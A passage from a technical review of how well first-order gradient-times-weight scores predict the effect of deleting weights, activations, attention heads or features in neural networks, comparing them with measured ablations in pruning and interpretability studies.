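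Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, report small first-order errors in much larger models, from 0.00074 to 0.018 in four models with 7 to 34 billion weights. They took these gradients with respect to the embeddings of the prompt, not the weights. The results therefore show that the output responds almost linearly to a change of prompt examples, although Zhang et al. present them as support for approximating fine-tuned models by a first-order expansion around the original weights. Their evidence on weights comes from smaller models, including a two-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic, where the average error was 2.4 percent.

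These errors are also too large to support claims about single weights. The 2.4 percent is a fraction of the model's output, not of the change in the output. In the Python model of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, the loss was about 2.34, and deleting an important weight changed it by 0.00042. An error of 0.1 percent of that loss would be 0.0023, more than five times the change from deleting the weight.

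### Sensitivity to small changes in the weights

The ratio that determines the relative error also determines how sensitive the gradient is to small changes in the weight. If the relative error is R, changing the weight by a small fraction ε changes its gradient by a fraction of about 2Rε. Rounding to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changes a number by at most about 0.4 percent. For the weight of 2 in the failure above, R is 10, so rounding it could change its gradient by 8 percent. For the toy weight of 0.02, the change would be less than 0.02 percent.

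Rounding affects all weights at once, and a weight's gradient also shifts when other weights change. Wang and colleagues' earlier comparison of one model pruned in two 16-bit formats reflects this combined effect. At up to 15 percent pruning, perplexity differed between the formats by at most 0.72, even where it had risen above 60. The comparison does not isolate the effect of changed weights, because the formats also round activations and gradients differently.

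Wang and colleagues' method, MoreauPruner, replaces the gradient with a smoothed version. It adds random noise to the weights, then searches for weights with a lower loss while penalizing distance from the original ones. It uses the direction and length of the resulting move in place of the gradient. Wang and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, this smoothed gradient changes at most in proportion to a change in the weights. At 20 percent pruning, smoothing reduced the difference between formats from 0.75 to zero on Wikipedia text and from 7.3 to 2.1 on the other test set.

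A stable score is easier to reproduce but not necessarily closer to the effect of deleting the weight. The smoothed gradient still describes the region around the weight's current value, and setting the weight to zero may move it outside that region. The search also takes many gradient computations instead of one.

### Averaging gradients along the path

A direct remedy is to average the gradient at several points between the weight and zero, which approximates the exact integral. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 to explain predictions from their inputs, is based on the same idea. Even a single gradient at the halfway point removes the curvature error. For the weight of 2, the gradient at 1 is −0.9, which gives the correct effect of +1.8.

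The table compares this approach with adding the curvature term. The first two rows show the change in loss, and the third shows the change in the first token's share of attention.

| Example | First-order | With curvature term | One halfway gradient | Ten gradients | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.02 | −0.0104 | −0.0102 | −0.0102 | −0.0102 | −0.0102 |
| Weight of 2 | −0.2 | +1.8 | +1.8 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
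| Saturated attention | −0.0027 | −0.0134 | −0.1413 | −0.4997 | −0.4997 |

Under saturation, estimating the effect of deleting a weight takes gradients at more than one point, because the slope is large only near the end of the weight's path to zero. Adding the curvature term barely improves the estimate, since the curvature at the starting point is also tiny. The term would still give a useful warning that the estimate is unreliable, because the relative error from the formula is about 4.

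*Whose Effect Is It?* found that gradients taken at the halfway point came close to the true effect in activation patching. When every pair of prompts appeared in both directions, the ordinary estimate's error was about twice as large as the halfway estimate's and had the opposite sign. The paper also notes that in 2025 Sharkey and colleagues listed as an open problem whether the first-order approximation is adequate.

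For a single weight, estimating the effect of deletion along a path takes more computation than measuring it directly. Each weight has its own path, along which all the other weights stay fixed, so every point on the path needs a forward and a backward pass for that weight alone. Setting the weight to zero and measuring the loss takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect.

Researchers could shrink all the weights together and obtain a gradient for each of them from every pass. Each integrated score would then be one weight's share of the effect of deleting the whole model, not the effect of deleting that weight alone. Most of the gradients would also come from a model too damaged to predict text.

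### Adding the curvature term

The curvature correction adds ½hw² to the first-order estimate. Zhang and Wang compute the equivalent term for activations with a Hessian-vector product. They take the gradient, multiply it by the planned change and differentiate the result. This gives the curvature in the direction of the change without building the full Hessian. It takes about three times the computation of a backward pass.

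They tested the correction on the five components with the largest true effects in each task, and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correction reduced the error from 19.8 to 8.4 percent on indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to complete a sentence with the right name. Dividing the change into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 3.5 percent. The improvement was much smaller on factual questions in Gemma-2-9B, where the error fell from 60.8 to 56.9 percent with five steps.

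A single correction can also make the estimate worse. On the name task in Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22.3 to 47.5 percent, because the change was too large for the curvature at the starting point to describe the whole path. With five steps, the error fell to 18.0 percent, and integrated gradients with ten steps gave 17.3 percent.

The reliability score helps select which estimates to correct. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 percent of all components, including 89 percent of those whose relative error was above 50 percent. Only about a third of the flagged components had errors that large. In GPT-2, an attention head that helps detect repeated tokens ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by the first-order estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

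Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task for a model with 8 billion weights, while their single-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours on the larger models. But both methods treat each component separately. Directly patching a component takes only one forward pass, so by the same reasoning as for weights, it should need less computation than either method.

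One method estimates the curvature h_i of every weight at once. It gives each weight a random sign z_i, computes the Hessian-vector product for the vector of signs, and multiplies each entry of the result by the same weight's sign. On average, this gives h_i for every weight. Suppose two weights have curvatures of 1 and 2, and the off-diagonal entry of the Hessian is 0.5. The signs (+1, +1) give 1.5 and 2.5, and the signs (+1, −1) give 0.5 and 1.5, so the averages are the correct curvatures, 1 and 2.

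A single draw also includes the off-diagonal entries linking each weight to every other, which cancel only over many draws. In a model with billions of weights, these entries can easily outweigh an ordinary weight's own curvature. The estimate is more useful for a weight whose curvature is large relative to its interactions, or for the total curvature of a group of weights, where some of the noise averages out.

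## What comparisons with real ablation have found

Researchers test the estimate directly by zeroing units one at a time and comparing the measured changes in loss with the predicted ones. They have done this for filters in image networks and for activations and learned features in language models. There appears to be no broad test for single weights in a language model, so most of the evidence comes from larger units.

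Most of these tests report a correlation. Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings of N units:

1 − 6 Σ d² / (N(N² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a unit's two ranks. The result is 1 if the orderings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With four units, swapping the top two gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Pearson's correlation compares the values themselves and is 1 if plotting one set against the other gives a rising straight line. Both correlations would still be 1 if every estimate were a tenth of the true effect, so neither measures whether the predicted sizes are right.

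### Filters in image networks

In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues removed the 4,224 feature maps in VGG-16 one at a time and ranked them by the measured effect. VGG-16 is an image network, which they had fine-tuned to recognize bird species. They compared this ranking with one based on activation times gradient. Within layers, the Spearman correlation between the two averaged 0.73, ranging from 0.95 in the first layer to 0.54 in the eighth. The average was 0.27 when they ranked feature maps by weight size instead. Across the whole network, the gradient score's correlation was 0.14, because the raw scores ranked feature maps in the early layers too high. Normalizing the scores within each layer raised the network-wide correlation to 0.73.

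The normalized gradient score also gave the best ranking across layers in three similar tests on networks adapted to small sets of bird or flower photos. It did worse on AlexNet, an older network trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. Its correlation with the oracle across all layers of AlexNet was 0.55, compared with 0.67 for weight size and 0.72 for the curvature score of *Optimal Brain Damage*.

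In a 2019 study, Molchanov and colleagues used larger networks and a few thousand ImageNet images. They zeroed whole filters one at a time and defined a filter's true importance as the squared change in loss. The table gives the Spearman correlation between this measure and each of three scores. The gate score is the squared slope for a gate placed just after a normalization layer. The weight score is the sum of the squares of gradient times weight over all the weights in a filter. The third score is the overall size of the filter's weights.

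| Network | Gate, within layers | Gate, all layers | Weight score, within layers | Weight score, all layers | Weight size, within layers | Weight size, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.870 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.874 | 0.651 | 0.587 |
| VGG11-BN | 0.974 | 0.999 | 0.627 | 0.983 | 0.603 | 0.812 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.849 | 0.932 | 0.836 | 0.817 | 0.737 | 0.300 |

Of the three scores, the weight score is closest to what researchers compute for language models, and it is clearly less accurate than the gate score. In two of the three networks, its correlation is higher across all layers than within layers. A score can do well across layers mainly by reflecting differences in importance between layers. In VGG11-BN, the weight score reached 0.983 across layers but only 0.627 within them, hardly better than weight size.

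Kendall's correlation depends on how many pairs of filters the two rankings put in the same order. Within the layers of ResNet-101, it was 0.710 for the gate score, 0.570 for the weight score and 0.493 for weight size. Ignoring ties, the gate score ordered about 86 percent of pairs correctly, the weight score 79 percent and weight size 75 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The gate score had a Pearson correlation across all layers of 0.925 for ResNet-101 and 0.967 for DenseNet-201. Molchanov and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that "we can almost exactly predict the change in loss for every neuron". Both the estimates and the measured effects are squared, so the comparison ignores whether removing a filter raises or lowers the loss. Squaring also gives the few largest effects most of the influence on a Pearson correlation. In VGG11-BN, the gate score had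 a Spearman correlation of 0.999 but a Pearson correlation of only 0.798, so a score can rank filters almost perfectly while estimating the sizes of their effects much less accurately.

Molchanov and colleagues also measured how much the curvature term helps. In ResNet-18, a smaller network trained on small CIFAR-10 images, the correlation across all layers was 0.924 with the linear term alone and 0.957 with both terms. The squared curvature score from *Optimal Brain Damage*, which leaves out the linear term, had a correlation of 0.901. Either term alone ranked these filters well.

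The placement of the gates mattered far more. Moving them before a normalization layer, which caused the fall from 0.955 to 0.275 mentioned earlier, also lowered the correlation across all layers from 0.924 to 0.295. Squaring a separate gradient for each image avoided most of the second drop, giving a correlation of 0.900. This is probably because this kind of normalization uses statistics from the whole batch of images, so the signed scores cancel over the batch but not for each image.

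### Attention heads

Michel and colleagues used gate slopes to rank attention heads for pruning. Measuring a pruned model's performance tests the ranking as a whole, but it does not show how well each head's score predicts the effect of removing only that head.

A more recent study compares gradients with the effect of redirecting each head's attention, rather than deleting the head. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) looked at words whose translation depends on an earlier sentence, such as "it", whose German translation depends on the gender of the noun it refers to. They forced one head at a time to give 99 percent of its attention to a chosen token, such as that noun, and measured how often the model gave the correct translation a higher probability than the wrong ones. They repeated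 this for thousands of combinations of heads and tokens, and compared the changes in accuracy with the gradient of a loss with respect to the attention.

Average precision, which is 1 if every combination that clearly improves accuracy is at the top of the gradient ranking, depended heavily on the loss. With the usual loss on the correct word, it was below 0.04 in six of seven settings and 0.36 in the seventh. With a loss that counts only cases where a wrong word has a higher probability than the correct one, it was between 0.45 and 0.68. The usual loss also falls when an intervention makes every pronoun more likely, which does not improve accuracy. Gradient-times-weight scores have the same limitation. Even if they predict the change in the usual loss perfectly, that loss can be a poor guide to which weights affect a model's accuracy.

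Maka and colleagues also tested EuroLLM 1.7B, one of their translation models, on completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. They measured the change in the difference between the names' logits and computed the slope from a loss that closely matches this difference. The slope and the measured change had a Pearson correlation of 0.67 and a Spearman correlation of 0.69. Part of the remaining disagreement may come from using the slope alone. A first-order estimate would multiply the slope by the planned change in attention, which is larger for a head that starts at 10 percent than for one that starts at 90 percent.

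For three heads, the slope was also recomputed at several levels of attention between 1 and 99 percent. The average slope over all examples changed steadily in one direction, but slopes for individual examples went up and down, and some changed sign. An estimate can therefore be reasonable for an average over many texts but wrong for a single text.

### Activations and learned features in language models

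Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, wanted to shorten a model's written reasoning by dropping the tokens that contribute least to the answer. To measure a token's contribution, they shrank its hidden-state vector after a given layer by a fraction ε, where ε = 1 deletes the vector, and recorded the drop in the correct answer's log-probability. The first-order prediction of this drop is ε times the dot product of the vector and its gradient.

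The test used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and eight solutions to school math problems. The median drop followed the prediction to within about 10 percent overall. This is surprisingly good, because the next layer normalizes the vector before using it, so that layer's input hardly changes until the vector is almost zero. But the figure covers only the quarter of token-and-layer combinations with the largest true effects, so it excludes cases where the estimate is large and the true effect is small. The median also doesn't show how far off the worst half of the estimates are.

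A second test by Zhao and colleagues compared the tokens selected by the estimate with those selected by exact zeroing. The two selections agreed on 72 percent of tokens when keeping the top 30 percent, and on 81 percent when keeping the top half. Random choice would give 30 and 50 percent. The estimate is clearly useful for selection, but more than a quarter of the tokens it placed in the top 30 percent were not in the top 30 percent under exact zeroing.

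The most detailed comparison in language models concerns features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of learned directions, called features, only a few of which are active on any token. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) deleted one feature at a time at every token except the first, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer and compared it with the first-order prediction for the same prompt. The prompts covered tasks such as naming capitals, adding numbers and completing a sentence with the right name.

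| Model | Feature-prompt pairs | Sign predicted correctly | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1,795 | 92.0% | 0.942 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10,727 | 90.5% | 0.597 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29,180 | 92.6% | 0.569 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,782 | 97.5% | 0.971 |

Both statistics are averages over tasks, and the sign figures leave out pairs where deletion had no effect. The sign figures are the best available evidence that the sign of a first-order estimate is usually right in a language model. The estimated sizes are less reliable. In the two Gemma models, the estimate predicted the direction of the change about as often as in GPT-2, but the correlation was much lower.

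In one example, the gradient closely predicted the effect of deleting each of two features in Gemma-2-9B. The model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Deleting one feature raised this to 0.403. Deleting the other hardly changed it, although that deletion altered the activations four times as much.

Guo and colleagues chose the features in these tests because their activations were statistically associated with the answers, so the features were not a random sample. There were also few distinct features, from 20 in Llama-3.1-8B to 287 in Gemma-2-9B. As an alternative to the gradient, they tried predicting the effect of deletion from how a feature's activation at the last token varied with the answer. This method got the sign right in only 17 to 35 percent of pairs, but it was a weak baseline because it predicted no change whenever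 the feature was inactive at the last token, and each of these cases counted as an error.

Guo and colleagues also measured how far from the starting point the estimate stays accurate, by adding or subtracting a multiple of a feature's direction at the last token. For steps of a quarter of a standard deviation, the estimate had the right sign for all 380 combinations of feature and task, and the median ratio of true to estimated effect was between 1.000 and 1.001. For a step as large as the feature's highest activation, the estimate was off by more than half its own size in 4 to 24 percent of cases, depending on the model and how they selected the features. At five times that distance, the error was that large in 39 to 74 percent of cases.

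The estimate also ranked features less accurately as the steps grew. Guo and colleagues tested whether it identified the feature with the largest effect per unit of change in 28 combinations of model and task. It did in all 28 for steps of one standard deviation, in 16 for steps equal to the highest activation, and in 5 for steps five times the highest activation, compared with about 3 expected from guessing.

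These step tests probably overstate how well the estimate predicts deletion. Guo and colleagues took half the difference between the effects of a step forward and an equal step backward, which cancels the curvature term, ½hd², because it is the same in both directions. Deletion moves the weight in only one direction, so the curvature error remains. The deletion results in the table are the better guide because they include this error.

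Averages over components can also hide systematic failures. For example, Kramár and colleagues found that queries and keys were ranked far too low because of saturated attention. A researcher who measures only the components with the highest estimates would miss these errors.

### From activations to weights

The step from activations to weights is only an analogy, although the two scores are closely related. Suppose an activation x_b feeds several outputs through the weights W_ab, and s_a is the slope of the loss with respect to output a. On a single token, the activation times its gradient is

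x_b Σ_a W_ab s_a = Σ_a W_ab x_b s_a

Each term on the right is the signed score of one outgoing weight on that token. If the activation is 2, the weights are 0.3 and −0.2, and both slopes are 0.1, the weights have scores of 0.06 and −0.04, and the activation has a score of 0.02, their sum. Zeroing the activation has the same effect as zeroing all of its outgoing weights on that token. The estimate for the activation can be accurate even if the estimates for the separate weights are not, because their errors may cancel.

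Deleting a weight also affects every token at once, whereas Zhao and colleagues changed one token's vector at a time. An activation differs from text to text, so its average score depends on how the activation and its gradient vary together. When Guo and colleagues replaced each prompt's gradient with an average over similar prompts, the average error in GPT-2 rose from 0.026 to 0.054 standard deviations of the log-probability. Averaging the gradients cannot add such an error to a weight's signed mean, because the weight is the same on every text.

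Deleting one weight usually changes an output far less than deleting an activation or a filter does, so curvature in the loss adds less error to the estimate. But the true effect is also tiny, and many weights have an average gradient so close to zero that even slight curvature can give the estimate the wrong sign. The tests on activations and filters do not show whether the smaller error or the smaller effect matters more for a typical weight.

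### Single weights and parameter components

No published study appears to have zeroed a broad sample of single weights in a language model, including weights with low scores, and compared each change in loss with −w_i g_i. There is therefore no established figure for how often the sign of a single weight's score matches the sign of the actual change in loss, or for how well the score ranks weights within a layer.

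Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim came closest to such a test, because they ablated single weights and measured the effects. They wanted to describe in words when each weight matters, and they chose weights at random from the models' feedforward layers rather than by gradient score. One backward pass over the same texts would have provided gradient estimates to compare with the ablation results.

Their results also show why the comparison is difficult in an ordinary model. Deleting any one of the weights they sampled in Pythia-70m changed the loss by less than 0.0001. Larger effects were common only in the two sparse models, where training had forced about 98 or 99 percent of the weights to zero. The comparison would be easier in those models, but their few remaining weights may behave differently from weights in a conventional model.

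Researchers who use the score to choose weights usually measure the effect of deleting them all together. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) looked for weights that make a model give in to a user's false beliefs. They averaged −w_i g_i over 512 examples of this behavior and selected 1,000 weights each in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, about one in ten million. They say they used the estimates only to select the weights and measured every reported effect by zeroing them. This avoids relying on the predicted effect sizes, but it doesn't test the prediction for any individual weight.

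In the same study, Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection with newly drawn examples, and 70 to 85 percent of the 1,000 weights were the same. Chance could not produce such an overlap among billions of weights, so the highest scores reflect something consistent about the model and the behavior rather than sampling noise alone. This doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because a weight whose estimate is wrong due to curvature or saturation will tend to get a similar wrong score from every sample of texts.

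The same question arises for parameter components, which are learned pieces that add up to a model's weights and can each include parts of many weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters on a given input. The estimate multiplies each entry of the component by the corresponding gradient and sums the products. Gradient times weight is the special case where a component contains a single weight.

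Later that year, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced stochastic parameter decomposition, which replaces these gradient attributions. They thought first-order attributions were often a poor approximation of a component's true importance. Their method instead learns to predict how far each component can be ablated without changing the output, and it is trained by ablating components by random amounts. Their decision reflects experience with the problem, but it gives no error rate for gradient times weight in a large language model.

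## Deleting many weights at once

Researchers rarely delete just one weight. They might delete a thousand to find out what a behavior depends on, or half of a model's weights to save memory. The first-order estimate for a set of weights is the sum of the estimates for its members. This sum can be far from the true effect even if the estimate for each weight is exact, because deleting one weight can change how much another matters.

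### How two weights interact

For two weights, the Taylor expansion is

L(0, 0) − L(w₁, w₂) = −w₁g₁ − w₂g₂ + ½h₁₁w₁² + ½h₂₂w₂² + h₁₂w₁w₂ + higher-order terms

The interaction term, h₁₂w₁w₂, appears only when both weights are deleted. Here h₁₂ is an off-diagonal entry of the Hessian, which measures how fast the gradient of one weight changes as the other weight changes. If the interaction term is positive, deleting both weights does more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

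Suppose the loss is (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂) and both weights are 0.9, so the loss is 0.01. Deleting either weight raises the loss by 0.09, to 0.1. The first-order estimate predicts this exactly, because the loss is linear in each weight while the other stays fixed. The estimates add up to 0.18, but deleting both weights raises the loss by 0.99, because the weights are redundant and either one is enough to keep the loss low. The interaction term, 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, accounts for the difference.

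Interactions can also be negative. If the loss is 1 − w₁w₂ and both weights are 1, deleting either one raises the loss from 0 to 1, and deleting the other as well leaves it at 1. The separate effects add up to 2, twice the effect of deleting both. A weight leading into a neuron and a weight leading out of it can interact in this way.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of weights, and 1,500 weights form about 1.1 million pairs. If each deletion alone raised the loss by 0.00001 and each pair added 0.0000001 on average, the separate effects would total 0.015 and the interactions 0.11. If the interactions had the same size but random signs, they would nearly cancel, leaving a total of around 0.0001. Interactions therefore matter most when the chosen weights have similar functions. The second-order expansion leaves out interactions among three or more weights.

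### Masking the weights with extreme scores

Datta and colleagues observed very large joint effects in LLaMA3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B. After training each model for the task being tested, they scored every weight in the attention and feedforward matrices, ranked the scores across the whole model, and zeroed up to two weights per million. They tested the models on programming problems (HumanEval and HumanEval+), math problems (GSM8K) and common sense (HellaSwag). The models had to write out their answers.

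In the collapse described at the start, masking about 1,500 weights brought LLaMA3.2-3B's scores close to zero on most of these tests. For equal numbers of weights with extreme sizes or gradients, the appendix says only that masking does not cause "consistent model collapse".

In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-4B was asked how much each person gets when Greg splits $20 equally with three siblings. The intact model answered $5. After masking the 8,000 weights with the largest absolute scores, it repeated the word "Greg" endlessly, and after masking the 8,000 whose deletion was predicted to raise the loss most, it also repeated a single token. After masking the weights whose deletion was predicted to lower the loss most, it still wrote fluently but divided the money by three instead of four. On a programming problem, masking 4,000 weights from either end of the ranking left the model unable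 to write the function. The model still solved both problems when the masked weights were chosen by weight size or gradient alone.

Datta and colleagues offer a theorem about small proportional changes to the weights, but it cannot explain the collapse that follows masking weights whose deletion should, by the estimate, lower the loss. The theorem is that, among all such changes of the same total size, the loss rises fastest when each weight changes in proportion to its score. This change shrinks the weights whose deletion should raise the loss and enlarges those whose deletion should lower it. Masking the second group shrinks them instead, so the theorem implies that the loss should fall, at least for small changes.

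Curvature is a more likely cause, because deletion is a large step and the estimate is least reliable for the highest-scoring weights in a row. Training on the task probably made the problem worse by bringing the average gradient closer to zero. The sign of a score then depends largely on which texts are in the sample, and weights with extreme scores, positive or negative, are those whose gradients vary a lot between texts. Such weights tend to have high curvature, so deleting them raises the loss whatever the sign of the score. Datta and colleagues found that positive and negative scores nearly balance within every layer. This fits the explanation but supports it only weakly, because the symmetries described earlier also make the scores of some groups cancel.

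Interactions between the masked weights may add to the damage, since most of these weights are in the last layers, where many may share inputs or feed the same outputs. To separate the effect of interactions from that of curvature, researchers could zero each of the 1,500 weights alone, add up the changes in loss, and compare the total with the change from zeroing them together. If the two matched, curvature alone would explain the collapse, but if the separate effects were small or negative, interactions would have to explain it. Datta and colleagues did not make this comparison.

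They also measured only task performance after masking, not the loss that the scores are meant to predict. The loss can fall even when performance gets worse. Suppose a correct answer has 100 tokens, and masking raises the probability of 99 of them from 0.90 to 0.95 but lowers the probability of the last from 0.6 to 0.3, below that of a wrong token. The average loss falls by about 0.047, but a model that always writes the most likely token, as the models did in these tests, gets the answer wrong. Dividing by three instead of four could be an error of this kind. Endless repetition probably comes with a higher loss on correct answers too, but only measuring the loss would show whether the estimate had the wrong sign.

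According to the appendix, the gradients used for scoring come from "the evaluation set of the corresponding task", and the performance tests use "a held-out evaluation set". The paper does not say whether these contain different examples. If they overlap, the masked weights were chosen partly using the test questions, and masking them might do less damage on new ones. Overlap is unlikely to explain why a model repeats one word, but it could affect smaller differences between methods.

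The masking experiments also lack a comparison with activation-based scores such as Wanda's, which might identify many of the same weights. It is therefore unclear whether finding these weights requires the gradient.

### Deleting the weights behind one behavior

Orgad and colleagues used better controls in their study of harmful responses. They deleted 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models, choosing the weights with the two-dataset selection described earlier. They then rated the models' responses to harmful requests with StrongREJECT, an automated scorer that gives 0 for a refusal or a harmless answer and 1 for a fully compliant, specific answer.

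The table shows the effect under two conditions. In the first, the researchers had disabled the models' ability to refuse, so more refusals could not explain a lower rating. In the second, they fine-tuned the original and pruned models on ordinary instructions, which tends to weaken safety training.

| Model | Rating with refusals disabled | Reduction after deletion | Rating after ordinary fine-tuning | Reduction after deletion |
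|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 82% | 0.300 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.64 | 95% | 0.204 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.66 | 91% | 0.224 | 32% |

The reductions reported with refusals disabled are the largest among settings that lowered accuracy on factual questions by at most five percentage points. They are probably somewhat overstated, because Orgad and colleagues chose the best setting using the same requests on which they measured the reductions. The fine-tuning results come from separate requests, and in those results the reduction was much smaller in the largest model.

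Among the models' other abilities, instruction following suffered the most. The new refusals of harmless financial questions came mainly from Llama, whose refusal rate rose from 2.3 to 70.1 percent. The Qwen models usually apologized and then answered.

In the random-weight control mentioned at the start, Orgad and colleagues deleted as many weights from each matrix as the original list did, and closely matched their sizes. Across three random draws, neither harmful responses nor general abilities changed noticeably, so the number and size of the deleted weights cannot explain the original result. The control did not match how the listed weights clustered in particular rows or neurons, so it does not show how much of the effect comes from that clustering.

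A second control tested whether the order of the scores matters. Orgad and colleagues kept the highest-ranked weights and deleted the same number from just below them. This also reduced harmful responses, but by less than deleting the highest-ranked weights did, and the difference was greater in the Qwen models and under the strongest test conditions. In Llama, deleting the lower-ranked weights also damaged instruction following more. The ranking is therefore informative even among high-scoring weights, although this test compares sets of weights rather than individual ones.

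The same method failed to isolate factual knowledge. Orgad and colleagues scored weights using the models' answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions and tried many settings. In all three models, deleting enough weights to reduce factual accuracy also reduced the models' ability to produce harmful responses, roughly in proportion. They conclude that factual recall depends on weights that many abilities share, and that their method cannot isolate every ability.

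That conclusion is plausible, but one experiment used harmful responses from altered versions of the models, while the other used factual answers from the models themselves. Signed scores tend to cancel on a model's own answers, so the scores for factual knowledge may have been noisier. Repeating the second experiment with reference answers would help to rule this out.

Orgad and colleagues claim only that the listed weights are necessary for the behavior. The weights are not sufficient, because the model collapses when all the others are set to zero. Their necessity is also limited, because fine-tuning the pruned models on harmful examples largely restored the behavior.

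A set of weights can also be necessary even when no single weight in it is. In the redundant pair above, the model works as long as either weight remains. Several different sets can also be necessary for the same behavior, just as deleting either weight does the full damage when the loss is 1 − w₁w₂. Orgad and colleagues found a possible example when they compared two ways of weakening refusals in Llama. One method deleted about 2,600 times as many weights as the other, and the two lists overlapped by only 0.02 percent, yet the effects on behavior were similar.

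For the same reason, little overlap between two lists does not show that two abilities are independent. Orgad and colleagues made separate lists of weights for producing harmful responses, refusing requests, explaining why a request is harmful and detecting harmful requests. The Jaccard overlap between any two lists was below 0.033, but deleting the weights for refusal also made the models worse at explaining and detecting harm.

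### Deleting the lowest scores

Compression relies on the lowest-ranked weights. An engineer who removes half of a model's weights needs to know which ones have little effect when deleted together, because billions of tiny errors can add up. In *Beyond Size*, Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2023) compared gradient-based scores with Wanda and SparseGPT on this task. They computed gradients on 128 passages from C4, ranked the weights within each row, and deleted the lower half without retraining. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text.

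| Score used for deletion | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 5.47 | 4.88 |
| Weight size | 16.03 | 6.83 |
| SparseGPT | 7.00 | 6.03 |
| Wanda | 6.92 | 5.97 |
| Weight size × sum of absolute gradients | 7.17 | 6.15 |
| Weight size × root of summed squared gradients | 7.09 | 5.96 |
| Wanda score + 100 × weight size × sum of absolute gradients | 6.86 | 5.88 |

All the scores that use gradients or activations do far better than weight size, and they differ little from one another. The combined score has a small advantage over Wanda in both models. The smaller model's perplexity ranged only from 6.86 to 6.89 across five random calibration sets, so the choice of calibration texts probably does not explain the advantage. On six common-sense and language tests, LLaMA-1-7B averaged 63.1 percent accuracy with the combined score and 61.2 percent with Wanda. The difference was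 much smaller for LLaMA-2-13B, which averaged 67.7 percent with the combined score and 67.6 percent with Wanda.

Wanda and the gradient scores are similar partly because ranking within rows discards much of what the gradient adds. But ranking across a whole layer with the combined score raised the smaller model's perplexity from 6.86 to 7.45.

The usual importance score, |w_i g_i|, adds the gradients of all the texts together before taking the absolute value. It was the only gradient score in the paper's test that directly estimates the change in average loss, but it was the worst guide to which weights could be deleted. Deleting half of LLaMA-2-7B's weights by this score gave a perplexity of 119.72, much worse than deleting by weight size. Gradients with opposite signs cancel when added, so the score can rank a weight low even if the weight matters on many individual texts.

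The single-weight estimates may still have been accurate. Deleting billions of weights involves so many interactions that even perfect single-weight estimates might lead to a poor choice of weights to delete. A score based on absolute or squared gradients may do better because it reflects curvature, which remains when the average slope is close to zero.

Ai and colleagues report that NIRVANA, which uses absolute scores to remove whole neurons and attention heads, preserves perplexity and task accuracy better than earlier methods of this kind at similar pruning rates. The method also selects its calibration texts and adjusts how much to prune from attention and feedforward layers, so the improvement does not come from the score alone. Because NIRVANA removes whole units while Wanda can delete scattered weights, their results are less directly comparable.

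The exact form of the score seems to matter even less when it only guides an approximation. In tests by Harder and colleagues, gradient times weight and squared gradients gave the same perplexity (11.27) as a score based on relevance propagation, which divides the model's output among the weights by fixed rules. Their method multiplies the squared error for each weight by 1 + 2I, where I is the weight's score divided by the layer's average. The error for a weight with a score of zero is still counted once, so a mistaken score does much less harm than it would if it decided which weights to delete.

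### Rescoring between deletions

Researchers can detect some interactions by deleting only part of the set, computing new gradients on the remaining model and then choosing the next weights. In the redundant pair, the estimated harm from deleting the second weight is 0.09 while the first is still present. After the first is deleted, the estimate rises to 0.9, which is exactly the harm the second deletion would do.

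To see how this can change the choice, add a third weight with a value of 1 to the model:

L = (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂) + 0.2(1 − w₃)

Weights w₁ and w₂ each have an importance score of 0.09, and w₃ has a score of 0.2. Deleting the two lowest-scoring weights, w₁ and w₂, at once raises the loss by 0.99. If the scores are recomputed after deleting w₁, then w₂ has a score of 0.9 and w₃ still has 0.2, so w₃ is deleted next. The total rise in loss is then only 0.09 + 0.2 = 0.29.

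The computation grows with the number of rounds. For the model with 8 billion weights in the earlier example, ten rounds of scoring would take about five minutes on one GPU. Rescoring after each of 1,500 deletions would take about 13 hours. Deleting weights in groups is a compromise, but it can still remove both members of a redundant pair in the same round. Rescoring also can't restore a weight whose earlier deletion was a mistake.

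Evidence on how much rescoring helps in practice is limited. Tanaka and colleagues observed that it delayed layer collapse in image networks pruned before training. Das and colleagues computed gradients only once, on the intact model, so their results do not show how much rescoring would help a language model.

### When retraining follows pruning

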